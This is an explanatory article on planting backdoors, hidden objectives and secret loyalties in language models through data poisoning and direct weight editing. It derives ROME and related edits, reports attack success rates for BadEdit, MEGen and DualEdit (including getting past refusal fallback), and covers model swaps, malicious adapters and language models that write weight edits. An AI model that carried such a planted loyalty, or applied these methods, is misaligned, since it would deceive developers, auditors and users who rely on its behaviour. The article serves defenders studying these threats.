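# Direct weight editing and data poisoning as ways to implant hidden objectives in AI models

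## What a hidden objective is, and two ways to put one into a model

Data poisoning and weight editing are two ways to change what an AI model does without its developer's knowledge. A model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large set of numbers with a fixed procedure for calculating with them, and training works out those numbers from examples. Nobody writes the model's behaviour as code, so a reviewer can't find a planted aim by reading the code. An attacker who wants the model to serve a concealed purpose can corrupt the examples, which is data poisoning, or change the numbers directly, which is weight editing. The developer's own staff are among the people best placed to do either.

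### Weights and training

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes these as layers of connected processing nodes, in which the strength of each connection is a number called a weight, or parameter. Text enters a language model as numbers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives according to its weights and passes the results on, and the last layer gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Even a small model used as a test target in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, 2026) has about 494 million weights.

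Training usually starts from random weights and improves them in small steps. At each step the training program takes a batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that is high when the model does badly on them. It then computes the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Finally it moves every weight a short distance the other way:

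θ′ = θ − η ∇L(θ; D)

Here θ is the set of all weights before the step, θ′ is the set after it, D is the batch of examples, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient, and η is the learning rate, a small number that scales the step. If a weight is 0.50, its gradient is 2.0 and the learning rate is 0.01, the new weight is 0.50 − 0.01 × 2.0 = 0.48. When a language model learns from ordinary text, the loss for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01.

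The loss is an average over the batch, so the gradient is an average of the gradients for each example. Each example therefore changes the weights slightly, and the final weights result from all these changes over a very large number of steps. A developer chooses the examples and the loss but not the value of any particular weight.

Developers build a model in stages. They collect and filter data, then pretrain the model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of processors. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but hasn't yet been trained to behave in a particular way. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, human raters or an automatic check score them, and training makes answers like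 the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers then combine the model with filters and tools, deploy the product, and often continue fine-tuning after release.

Throughout training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment. The model that reaches customers is also a checkpoint. Bad examples can enter at several stages, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) names pretraining, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. A person with the right access can also alter the saved file between any two stages.

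### Backdoors, hidden objectives and secret loyalties

The simplest thing to plant is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular input, called the trigger, is present. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, give the example of a coding model that writes subtly vulnerable software only when clues in the code suggest that it is working for the US government. Researchers score a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. A model that gave the attacker's answer to everything would score 100%, so Wang and colleagues also measure accuracy on ordinary inputs and how often the attacker's answer appears without the trigger.

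A hidden objective is an aim that a model pursues and that nobody has disclosed to its developer, auditors or users. Training can also give a model hidden objectives that no one intended. A secret loyalty is a hidden objective to advance the interests of a particular person or organisation. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, call this beneficiary the principal, and mention hostile states and AI company executives as candidates. They distinguish secret loyalties from overt ones, such as a directive in a developer's published specification for its model. Critics, customers and regulators can argue about a published directive, but they can't argue about a secret loyalty until somebody finds it.

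Some cases are hard to classify under this definition. Kwon and colleagues cite a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The model was xAI's Grok 4, the individual was Elon Musk, and xAI called the behaviour unintended. On a loose reading, the behaviour would qualify because nobody had told users about it. But the research group Forethought, summarising the paper in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, requires that somebody caused the loyalty on purpose, and by xAI's account nobody did. The stricter reading is more useful for comparing methods of attack, since an accident doesn't involve an attacker choosing a method.

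### From one trigger and one action to open-ended loyalty

Two planted loyalties can differ enormously in what they ask of the model. Kwon and colleagues sort them along two axes. Activation breadth runs from a narrow trigger that the attacker has defined to continuous activation, where the model itself assesses every situation for an opportunity. Action breadth runs from one action fixed in advance to whatever actions the model judges will help. An example for each corner:

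| | One fixed action | Actions the model chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow trigger | The model writes insecure code when a certain phrase appears in the prompt, and at no other time. | A codeword sets the model to advancing its principal's interests, by whatever means the task at hand offers. |
| Continuous activation | The model leans towards the same government in every answer on politics. | The model looks for openings to help its principal in all its work, including any work it does on building later models. |

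The top left corner is the ordinary backdoor. A loyalty there is hard to distinguish from a planted reflex that happens to benefit somebody. The word "objective" is hardly needed for it, but is needed on the right-hand side, where the attacker has specified an end and left the means to the model. Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, is most concerned about loyalties at the far end of either axis. The always-on political slant is one of these, but Banerjee and Aarne rank it as the least concerning kind of subversion because evaluators can find it by repeatedly asking about politics.

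Real examples can fall between these extremes. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built models that favour one politician, but only in conversation with a user whose extreme views, if acted on, would help that politician. The condition is broader than a phrase because the model has to recognise a kind of person, while the action is narrower than free choice because the model always responds by encouraging the user. Lamerton and Roger call this a narrow secret loyalty and place it on a single scale between the fixed-trigger backdoor and the full secret loyalty. Two axes describe it better because the condition and the action can widen separately.

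Banerjee and Aarne think a basic backdoor and a sophisticated secret loyalty differ mainly in how capable the model is, and that the attack may be technically the same in both cases. Poisoned data that gives a weak model a crude bias might give a stronger model a goal that it schemes to achieve. If so, action breadth depends on the model as well as the attacker, and results on small models may understate what the same method would do to a large one.

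### Where one channel ends and the other begins

The two methods change different terms in the formula for a training step. Data poisoning changes D, the training data. The attacker inserts examples or alters existing ones, and the developer's usual training updates the weights using the poisoned data. Weight editing changes θ, the weights themselves. The attacker takes a trained checkpoint and writes new values into it, found by calculation or by hand, without training the model on examples of the new behaviour in the ordinary way. Poisoning therefore depends on the model learning the intended behaviour from the data, while editing requires the attacker to know or work out which weight values produce it.

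NIST makes nearly the same distinction, based on whether the attacker controls the training data or the model and its parameters. It lists control of the source code as a separate capability. Rewriting the loss function or the reward changes L, which belongs to neither channel. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) also separates injecting samples that carry a trigger from editing parameters directly.

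Other authors are less consistent. Wang and colleagues classify Kurita and colleagues' early attack on pretrained language models as data poisoning, while *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) classifies it as weight manipulation. Both classifications have some basis, because the attack trains on poisoned examples and can also overwrite a few of the weights directly. A method can use examples and still be weight editing. BadEdit, a backdoor method that the same survey describes, needs about 15 samples, but it uses them to calculate new weight values instead of training the model on them in the ordinary way.

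A harder case to classify is one where the attacker copies the model, fine-tunes the copy privately on poisoned examples, and then replaces the approved checkpoint with it. Banerjee and Aarne call this a model swap. It resembles data poisoning because the model learns the behaviour from poisoned examples. It also resembles weight editing because the attacker needs access to the developer's weights, though nobody calculates an edit. A model swap is best treated as a separate category, because a defender who classifies it as poisoning will search the developer's dataset, which never contained the poisoned examples, and one who classifies it as editing will expect a small, targeted change when the whole file is new.

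NIST classes any malicious model that an outside supplier offers for others to build on as "model poisoning", however the supplier made it. That is reasonable for a buyer, who receives a set of weights, but it makes NIST's category wider than weight editing.

Adapters also straddle the line. An adapter is a small add-on that adjusts a model while its original weights stay as they were. In the common variety, called LoRA, training leaves a large weight matrix W alone and fits two thin matrices, B and A, whose product the model adds to it. Apart from a scaling constant,

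W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. Lamerton and Roger set the rank, which is the width of the thin matrices, to 16. At that rank, B and A together would hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as W. People share adapters as separate files, and anyone can merge one into a model by addition. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes this as a distribution channel of its own, in which a malicious adapter can keep its backdoor after the merge with no further training.

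An adapter is trained on examples but added directly to the model's weights, so how to classify the attack depends on whose training run produced the adapter. If the conversations behind Lamerton and Roger's models had ended up in a developer's own fine-tuning set, that would be data poisoning, whether the developer trained an adapter or the full weights. If an attacker had trained the adapter privately and merged it into the developer's checkpoint, the developer's dataset would be clean and the attack would closely resemble the model swap, but with a much smaller file to insert undetected. Both attacks could produce the same weights, but they touch different parts of the developer's process, and the part an attack touches is where a defender has a chance of noticing it.

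### Four points of comparison

These attacks differ in the access they require. An attacker may need only a public web page that the developer's crawler will collect, or may need access to a private fine-tuning set or the stored checkpoints, which far fewer people can reach. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who can already write to the weights before release, and make no claim about how the attacker would get that access.

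Both methods may also leave traces. Poisoned examples may remain in a stored dataset. An edit may show up in the weight difference, the result of subtracting one checkpoint's weights from another's. Either method may leave a record in the logs, or a mark on the finished model that an auditor could find without knowing the trigger.

A planted behaviour is of little use to the attacker if later training removes it, and a model rarely stays unchanged after the implant. It may go through safety training, or a customer may fine-tune it.

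Finally, the appeal of each channel to an insider, a person with authorised access to a developer's data, code or weights, can depend on who the insider is and what they want to plant. Banerjee and Aarne's insiders include both the engineers who handle training pipelines every day and the executives who can override security controls, while Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) treats the leaders of AI projects as the greatest risk. These people differ in their access and their fear of discovery, so they may prefer different channels. A fixed response is much easier to plant than an aim, and the balance between the channels could shift if goal-editing, meaning weight editing that changes what a model pursues across situations, became reliable.

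## How direct weight editing works

Editing a model's weights directly requires knowing which weights to change and what values to give them. The best-known method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), came out of research on how language models store facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tested a theory about where GPT models store facts by rewriting the weights there and checking whether the fact changed. ROME is short enough to derive in full, and later methods for planting backdoors use much the same algebra.

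### The feed-forward layer as a store

Today's language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for every token of the text and updates these vectors layer by layer. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part then works on each token separately. The feed-forward part consists of two matrix multiplications with a simple function between them:

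k = σ(W_in x)

v = Wk

Here x is the token's input vector, W_in is the first weight matrix, and σ is a function that acts on each number separately (the simplest version replaces negative numbers with zero). W is the second weight matrix, and v is the result, which the layer adds to the token's vector. The middle vector k is typically four times as long as x, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). In GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, x has 4,096 numbers and k has 16,384, so W alone has about 67 million weights.

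In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva and colleagues pointed out that a feed-forward layer does almost the same calculation as a key-value memory, which compares an input with a set of keys and returns the corresponding values. They conjectured that each key in the first matrix detects a pattern in the text, and that the matching value in the second represents the words likely to follow. Meng and colleagues read the layer more coarsely, treating the whole vector k as one key and the whole vector v as one value. A single matrix W can hold many such pairs, as long as Wk is close to the right value for each key. If k is the key for "Space Needle", v represents what the model has learned about the Space Needle, including that it is in Seattle.

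To find the layers that do this, Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on 1,000 facts it knew. It gave the correct word an average probability of 27%, which fell to about 8.5% when they added random noise to the subject's name. They then repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring a different part of the model's internal state to its value from the clean run. Restoring a single vector in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points. Around the same position, restoring feed-forward outputs raised it by up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs raised it by only 1.6. ROME therefore edits W in one middle layer and takes its key from the last token of the subject.

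This kind of tracing is better evidence of how a model recalls a fact than of where to edit it. Hase and colleagues found surprising differences between the two in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). Meng and colleagues themselves conjectured that any middle layer could hold any fact.

### Deriving the edit

Let the columns of a matrix K be the keys that the layer already handles, and the columns of V the values it should return for them. ROME assumes that training has left W as the best fit to these pairs, meaning that the total squared error ‖WK − V‖² is as small as it can be. Setting the derivative of that error to zero gives

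WC = VKᵀ, where C = KKᵀ

and ᵀ stands for swapping rows and columns. The editor has one key k and wants the layer to return a new value v* for it. The new matrix W′ should therefore keep ‖W′K − V‖² as small as possible while meeting the condition W′k = v*. The standard technique for such a condition, a Lagrange multiplier, brings in an unknown vector Λ:

W′C = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from this one removes V. Multiplying what remains by C⁻¹, the inverse of C, gives

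W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

To find Λ, multiply both sides by k and set the result equal to v*. Then Λ = (v* − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k), and the edit is

W′ = W + (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The first bracket is the gap between the value the editor wants and the value the layer returns now. The row (C⁻¹k)ᵀ determines which inputs receive the correction, and the denominator is a number that scales the update so that k receives the full correction. A column multiplied by a row is a matrix of rank one, which gives the method its name and makes the change a LoRA product BA of the lowest possible rank. In GPT-J, 20,480 numbers are enough to specify the change, although it can alter all 67 million entries of the matrix.

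An editor has to estimate C, k and v*. Meng and colleagues estimated C from a sample of Wikipedia text. For k, they ran the subject's name through the model after 50 short random openings and averaged the keys, so that the edit wouldn't depend on one context. For v*, they used gradient descent to find a vector that makes the model give the new answer when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A penalty discourages any vector that also changes what the model predicts after the words "[subject] is a". This search resembles training, but it changes only a temporary vector. ROME counts as weight editing because the formula then changes the weights in a single step.

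### Why edits leak

A layer whose keys and values each contain two numbers illustrates the formula. Let W and C both be the 2×2 identity matrix, so the layer returns every key unchanged, and let k = (1, 0) and v* = (0, 1). Then v* − Wk = (−1, 1), C⁻¹k = (1, 0) and the denominator is 1. The change to W has rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0), so W′ has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

| Key | Output before the edit | Output after the edit | Share of the correction received |
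|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | 0.6 |

Multiplying W′ by any key q gives the general rule:

W′q = Wq + s(v* − Wk), where s = kᵀC⁻¹q / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The last column shows s, the share of the correction that each key receives. The key (0, 1) is at right angles to the edited key and receives none. The key (0.6, 0.8) points partly in the same direction and receives 60%, even though the editor intended the correction only for the edited key. The formula depends only on how much two keys overlap, not on what an input is about, and related subjects tend to have overlapping keys.

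The matrix C makes the fit protect inputs that are frequent in the sample text and push the disturbance towards rare ones. Suppose the sample had contained nine more keys at (0.6, 0.8). C would then have rows (4.24, 4.32) and (4.32, 6.76), and the share at (0.6, 0.8) would drop from 0.6 to about 0.09. But the share at (0, 1), which was zero, would become about −0.64. A real layer has thousands of dimensions instead of two, so there are far more ways to put the disturbance where few inputs will meet it.

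Meng and colleagues measured leakage with CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements, each with paraphrases and questions about neighbouring subjects for which the old answer is still correct. On GPT-J, the edit made the false answer more likely than the true one for 99.9% of the statements and 99.1% of the paraphrases. The true answer was more likely on 78.9% of the neighbouring questions, down from 83.0% before the edit. On GPT-2 XL, that share fell from 78.1% to 75.4%. Fine-tuning one layer of GPT-J inserted the same statements just as reliably, but the true answer was then more likely on only 10.3% of the neighbouring questions.

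An edit barely affects a model's answers to unrelated questions. In a second test, with control questions from a wide range of subjects, GPT-2 XL's accuracy on those questions was 24.2% both before and after ROME. This fits the formula, since distant keys barely overlap with the edited one. Spot checks with random questions are therefore a poor way to look for an edit.

ROME can also leak far more than it did in 2022, changing answers that the edit should leave alone. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026), single ROME edits cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score for locality, the preservation of those answers, from 56.73 to 23.39. Llama-2-7B-Chat's score fell from 43.75 to 19.45. The tests differ from CounterFact, so the sizes of the drops aren't directly comparable, but the formula evidently doesn't guarantee low leakage.

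ROME also changes only one fact at a time, and only in one direction. Editing a model to say that a landmark is in Paris doesn't make it name that landmark when asked for landmarks in Paris. Fifteen volunteers compared text from models edited with ROME and with a constrained form of fine-tuning. They found ROME's text more consistent with the inserted fact but somewhat less fluent. Meng and colleagues didn't investigate goals, or other kinds of belief such as logical or numerical ones.

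### Writing many pairs at once

MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues published later in 2022, writes many pairs in one calculation and spreads the change over several layers. It gives up ROME's strict condition and treats the new pairs as extra data for the fit. If the columns of K₁ are the new keys and those of V₁ the new values, the change to W is

Δ = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

In the two-number example, this moves the output for (1, 0) only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5), because the old pairs count as much as the new one.

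AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues introduced in 2024, prioritizes preserving the old pairs. It restricts the change to directions that the existing keys don't use, so the outputs for those keys stay the same. In the two-number example, the existing keys fill the whole plane, so AlphaEdit couldn't change anything. In a real layer, the existing keys barely use some directions, and AlphaEdit makes its edits in those.

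### From false facts to backdoors

Meng and colleagues warned that people could use direct editing to add malicious misinformation to a model. In July 2023 the French company Mithril Security demonstrated this with PoisonGPT. Its staff used ROME to make GPT-J name Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. They then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, under a name resembling that of GPT-J's real developer. The edited model scored almost the same as the original on a standard benchmark. PoisonGPT had no trigger, so anyone who asked about the Moon landing could have noticed the false answer. The demonstration was mainly about supply chains, since people who downloaded a model had no good way to check where its weights came from.

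*BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) added the trigger, treating it as the key and the attacker's chosen output as the value. A subject such as the Space Needle appears in fairly predictable contexts, but a trigger has to work in any text, and its key changes with the words around it. One averaged key would miss many of these variants. Li and colleagues therefore took a separate key and value from each of 15 short examples and wrote them into three neighbouring layers with a formula like MEMIT's. To preserve ordinary behaviour, they also added key-value pairs from untriggered versions of the examples, with the correct answers as targets. A backdoor edit depends on leakage because the correction has to reach every input that contains the trigger and as few others as possible.

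The main experiments used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. When a trigger appeared, the edited models were supposed to give a film review the wrong sentiment, put a news story in the wrong category, give the same false answer to questions about people's native languages, or express dislike of whatever topic the user had raised. With no worked examples in the prompt, the attacks succeeded 96.4% to 100% of the time. The edit took 120 seconds on GPT-2 XL and 380 seconds on GPT-J. On three other models, with 7 to 13 billion weights, success rates were 91.6% to 100%.

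Li and colleagues compared BadEdit with fine-tuning GPT-2 XL on poisoned examples. With the same 15 samples, fine-tuning reached 73.65% on the sentiment task. With the full set of 67,349, it reached 99.37%, but took 2.2 hours and cut the model's score on an unrelated question-answering test by 29%. BadEdit barely changed that score, from 44.5 to 44.3. The comparison is fair for an attacker who has a copy of the model and wants to alter it with little compute. It is less informative about an attacker who slips examples into somebody else's dataset, because the developer would have trained the model anyway.

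Two other results suggest that the planted link was shallow. The sentiment backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 61% on GPT-2 XL and to 58% on GPT-J when the label was "bad" instead of "negative". The edit had tied the trigger partly to the word "negative", whereas an aim of making films look bad would have carried over to the synonym. Larger models also needed more samples. With 5 to 11 samples, success was considerably higher on the model with 1.5 billion weights than on one with 13 billion.

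BadEdit mostly targeted single labels or stock openings. *MEGen* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2024; published at ACL 2025) extended the approach to free text. When triggered, the edited chat models still carried out the user's task, such as summarising a news story, but included harmful material in the reply. Sometimes they repeated the attacker's phrase and elaborated on it, and sometimes they produced related material without the phrase. This behaviour is broader than producing a fixed label, but the edit still specifies a kind of content rather than a goal for the content to serve.

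With 5 to 30 samples, editing Llama-2-7b-chat took between 37 and 243 seconds. Without worked examples in the prompt, the success rate was above 91% on every task, except that on factual questions it fell from 94.0% with 20 samples to 62.8% with 30. Qiu and colleagues discuss one limit, which is that adding worked examples to the prompt weakened the trigger. In the worst case, on news categories, the success rate fell from 99.8% to 66.7%, which they attribute to the more complex context. On Baichuan2-7b-chat, the other model they tested, the edit also cut accuracy on ordinary film reviews from 89.90% to 70.75%, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that such edits have few side effects.

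In both BadEdit and MEGen, people choose the key and the value, and a fixed formula turns them into weights. Wang and colleagues instead asked language models to write the edits.

### Trained refusals and long replies

An edit of this kind changes the output of a few layers at one position in the text. The rest of the reply still depends on the developer's training, which in a chat model includes training to refuse harmful requests. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *DualEdit* that edited models often began to comply, then added an apology or a refusal partway through the answer, which they call safety fallback. In models edited with earlier methods, the probability of refusal words often rose between about the 10th and the 27th token, while the model's attention to the trigger fell.

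On three chat models and three sets of harmful requests, BadEdit's success rate ranged from 46% to 67%, far below its results on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The task was also harder, because the backdoor had to overcome refusal training rather than just change a label. DualEdit keeps ROME's formula but changes the search for v* so that the vector makes agreement more likely and refusal less likely. Success rose to between 59% and 88%, but between 18% and 54% of outputs still fell back into refusal. Some of the measured success was also unrelated to the edit, since the unedited Llama-3.1-8B already complied with 31% of one set of requests by the same measure.

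Jiang and colleagues list three limits: the attacker needs full access to the weights, they have demonstrated the method only with a single trigger, and it targets short, formulaic openings such as "Sure". They expect long, coherent replies to be harder to produce, because the search for v* becomes more complex as the target text grows. The edits also reduced general ability somewhat. The average loss across seven benchmarks and three models was under 1.48%, but the results varied by model. Llama-2-7B improved slightly, while Llama-3.1-8B lost 1.92 points and Qwen2.5-7B lost 2.96. The largest drop on one benchmark was about 7 points, for Qwen2.5-7B on a set of hard school science questions.

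### Interference between many edits

Leakage also makes edits interfere with one another. In the two-number example, the first edit changed the output for (0.6, 0.8) from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4). If a second edit restores the old output, it leaks back onto (1, 0), whose output moves from the desired (0, 1) to (0.36, 0.64). This undoes about a third of the first edit.

Over long sequences of edits, the changes to the weights tend to accumulate more than they cancel out. *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026) tracked successive edits to models that handle both images and text. Early edits changed varied parts of the weights, but later ones repeatedly changed the same few parts, mostly in the same direction. These accumulated changes overwrote earlier edits.

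Enough successive edits can ruin a model's general ability. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) tested models after 1,000 edits on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. A Qwen model edited with AlphaEdit scored 27.5%, and a Mistral model edited with MEMIT scored 24.25%. The Qwen model edited with MEMIT still scored 60.5%, and the paper gives no principled reason for the difference. Its MEMIT runs estimated C from fewer samples than the published method uses, which may have made MEMIT look worse. For a defender, the most useful finding is that the edits still worked 100% of the time in these runs and the usual check on neighbouring facts looked unremarkable, so only a test of general ability exposed the damage.

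Models that write code break in a similar way. *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* (2025) found that ROME and MEMIT failed almost completely as edits to programming interfaces accumulated, and one model stopped producing usable output. GRACE, which leaves the original weights unchanged and keeps new knowledge in an added store, performed best. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes such methods from those that modify weights, and notes that extra parameters are easier for a defender to detect.

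Newer methods allow more edits before a model's general abilities deteriorate. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) describes a method that multiplies the weight matrix W by an orthogonal matrix, a kind of rotation, instead of adding an update to it. This preserved general ability over long runs of edits in which older methods degraded it. *HiEdit* (2026) describes a method that avoids rewriting the same fixed set of weights for each edit. In its tests, most general abilities fell sharply after 5,000 edits with earlier methods, but HiEdit maintained them up to 20,000.

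Interference between edits does not protect a model against a single backdoor, which takes a few dozen key-value pairs at most. It is a bigger problem for an attacker who tries to build a hidden objective out of separate edits, one for each situation in which the model should act on it.

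## Language models that edit other models' weights

ROME, BadEdit and similar methods all depend on an expert to choose the layer, collect the background statistics and derive the formula for the update. In 2026 several groups gave that work to a language model. In the best-known attempt, from MIT in November, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of other networks and asked it to identify what those networks did, repair them or write new ones. They didn't let Astra write training loops, so it had to find the new values by reasoning or experiment. They call this weight-space programming.

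### Writing a network from nothing

Astra's most striking result was on a miniature version of Breakout, the video game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Astra received a description of the game, its source code and the layout of a network with 20,486 weights, all set to zero. It filled in the weights in a single reply, without running any code, and the network scored 517 points. A network of the same shape scored 25 after 500 million steps of training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. That baseline is probably weak. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues point to a well-tuned PPO network that reached about 679, though perhaps under different scoring (*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, 2026).

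Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute in London spent three days repeating the MIT experiments. Astra wrote three Breakout networks for them, which scored 514, 550 and 307. To rule out that Astra was reproducing a network from its training data, they made two new versions of the game, one mirrored left to right and one upside down. A network that Astra had written for ordinary Breakout scored 0.5 and 0.0 on these, while the networks it wrote for the new versions averaged 515.

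Astra's networks look nothing like trained ones. In the MIT group's Breakout network, only 815 of the 20,486 weights are non-zero. The first layer has six working units: two detect the ball's direction, and four compute where it will come down. The second layer moves the paddle there. The bricks don't affect the paddle's moves. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to translate a Breakout network back into Python without running it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. In effect, Astra had designed a program and compiled it into weights. Older models could design such a program but couldn't compile it. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, wrote a Breakout program that scored 580 and a network that scored about 31.

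Handwritten digits are a harder test because nobody can write a short program that recognises a 9. Under the same conditions, with no access to the images, Astra's digit networks classified 49.6% of images correctly on average. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gets 82.0%, and training a network of the same shape gets 96.7%.

### Repairing a small language model

Takehi and colleagues also asked Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, an open language model with 0.8 billion weights, better at mathematics. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and the model's score on the MATH-500 problem set rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Most of the gain came from stopping the model from repeating itself. The share of its answers that hit the length limit fell from 93% to 33%.

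Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructed the edit from the published logs. When Qwen gets stuck in a loop, its internal vectors shift in a consistent direction. Astra estimated that direction, u, by comparing the vectors for looping and productive versions of the same short texts. The output of a feed-forward layer is a weighted sum of the columns of its second matrix, so a column w pushes the model towards looping to the extent that it points along u. Astra replaced selected columns with

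w′ = w − α(uᵀw)u

Here u has length one, and α sets the strength of the correction. Setting α = 1 removes the column's component along u. Astra settled on α = 6, so a column that had pushed towards looping with strength a now pushed away from it with strength 5a. It edited 64 columns of 1,024 numbers in each of two layers, or 131,072 weights in total. In each layer, this is a rank-one change like ROME's, but it suppresses a tendency wherever it arises instead of rewriting the response to one key.

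Finding the patch took much longer than applying it. *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (Franzen, 2026) reports 158 conversational turns, 80 Python runs and 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours lost to an outage. By Barry's count, Astra found u in 15 minutes, then spent about eight hours choosing the columns and α by trial and error. Barry replaced that search with a linear program, a standard optimisation method that solves such a problem in about a minute. The resulting edit changed an eighth as many weights as Astra's and did about equally well on MATH-500, scoring 51.7% against 50.9% in the same tests. When a simple repetition detector was used to find the direction, with no language model involved, the score was still 47.8%.

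The repair also depended on the model having a looping problem. Gemma 3 270M, a smaller model that rarely loops, went from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. Repeated attempts at the same task can also produce very different results. In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Astra edit the same Qwen model for mathematics three times and got gains of 29.45, 5.00 and 27.30 percentage points. In six of 16 runs on various tasks, Astra kept the original weights because it couldn't confirm an improvement.

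Hu and colleagues also tried a model with nine billion weights. The best candidate edit for mathematics raised its score on practice problems by almost 30 points but lowered its score on MATH-500 by 0.35 points. The unedited model already scored 97.7% on MATH-500, which left almost no room for a gain, so the result is weak evidence that larger models are harder to edit.

### The dispute over understanding

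Critics responded within days. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, grouped the experiments by the tools and information Astra had. Astra read raw weights without tools in only three of them, on networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights. Every experiment on a language model used Python, and for the Qwen repair Astra could also run the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems. Honnibal argues that these were different techniques presented together, and that a single technique that could both write a game-playing network and improve a language model would imply a deep capability.

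Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, thinks a competent human researcher would have fixed Qwen the same way, since finding and suppressing an unwanted direction is already common practice. Goedecke finds the fix impressive and compares it to patching a compiled program, but expects people who want a better model to keep training it, just as programmers still improve a program by rewriting its source code.

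In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) accepts the MIT group's measurements and credits the group with releasing complete logs, but objects that turning a hand-designed algorithm into weights doesn't show an understanding of weights that training has produced. Maier also notes that the group ran the Qwen repair only once for each budget. With 25 runs of the target model instead of 50, the score reached only 14.1%.

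Later work on reading weights mostly supports Maier. Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games of their own and found that Astra recovered the board layout but mostly missed the rules, such as which action did what. Astra could often identify a poisoned language model from its weights, but never determined what the poison did. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) reordered an image classifier's output labels and gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights. Opus correctly identified which outputs belonged together, but got every name wrong because it assumed the dataset's usual order.

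The critics are probably right about understanding, but this should give defenders little reassurance. Earlier attacks required an expert like Goedecke's competent researcher. With a model that only matches that researcher, an attacker no longer needs to be an expert.

### What models can and can't edit

*WeightBench* tests these abilities more systematically. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, set 42 tasks on networks ranging from 2,000 to 7 billion weights. They blocked training and strictly limited how often a model could run the network it was working on. Each task has a score between 0 and 1:

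S = G · e^(−2.23D) · (1 − 0.1u) · (1 − 0.1c)

G is the share of the possible improvement that the model achieved, and D is the damage to the target's other abilities. The last two terms are small penalties for how much of the allowed edit size (u) and computation (c) the model used. A 10% drop in other abilities cuts the score by a fifth.

| Type of task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol | DeepSeek v4-flash |
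|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a network's properties from its weights | 0.744 | 0.928 | 0.470 |
| Writing a network from zeros | 0.829 | 0.863 | 0.000 |
| Repairing a fault | 0.404 | 0.571 (9 of 13 tasks) | 0.187 |
| Telling an impossible edit from a hard one | 0.492 | 0.260 | 0.181 |
| Compressing a model without data | 0.207 | 0.220 | 0.238 |

Opus 5.5 averaged 0.535 across the five types. On the 38 tasks that both models attempted, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 0.568 and Opus 0.546. These scores are lower bounds because an automatic audit gives any suspicious run a zero until a person reviews it, and no one had reviewed any of those runs yet.

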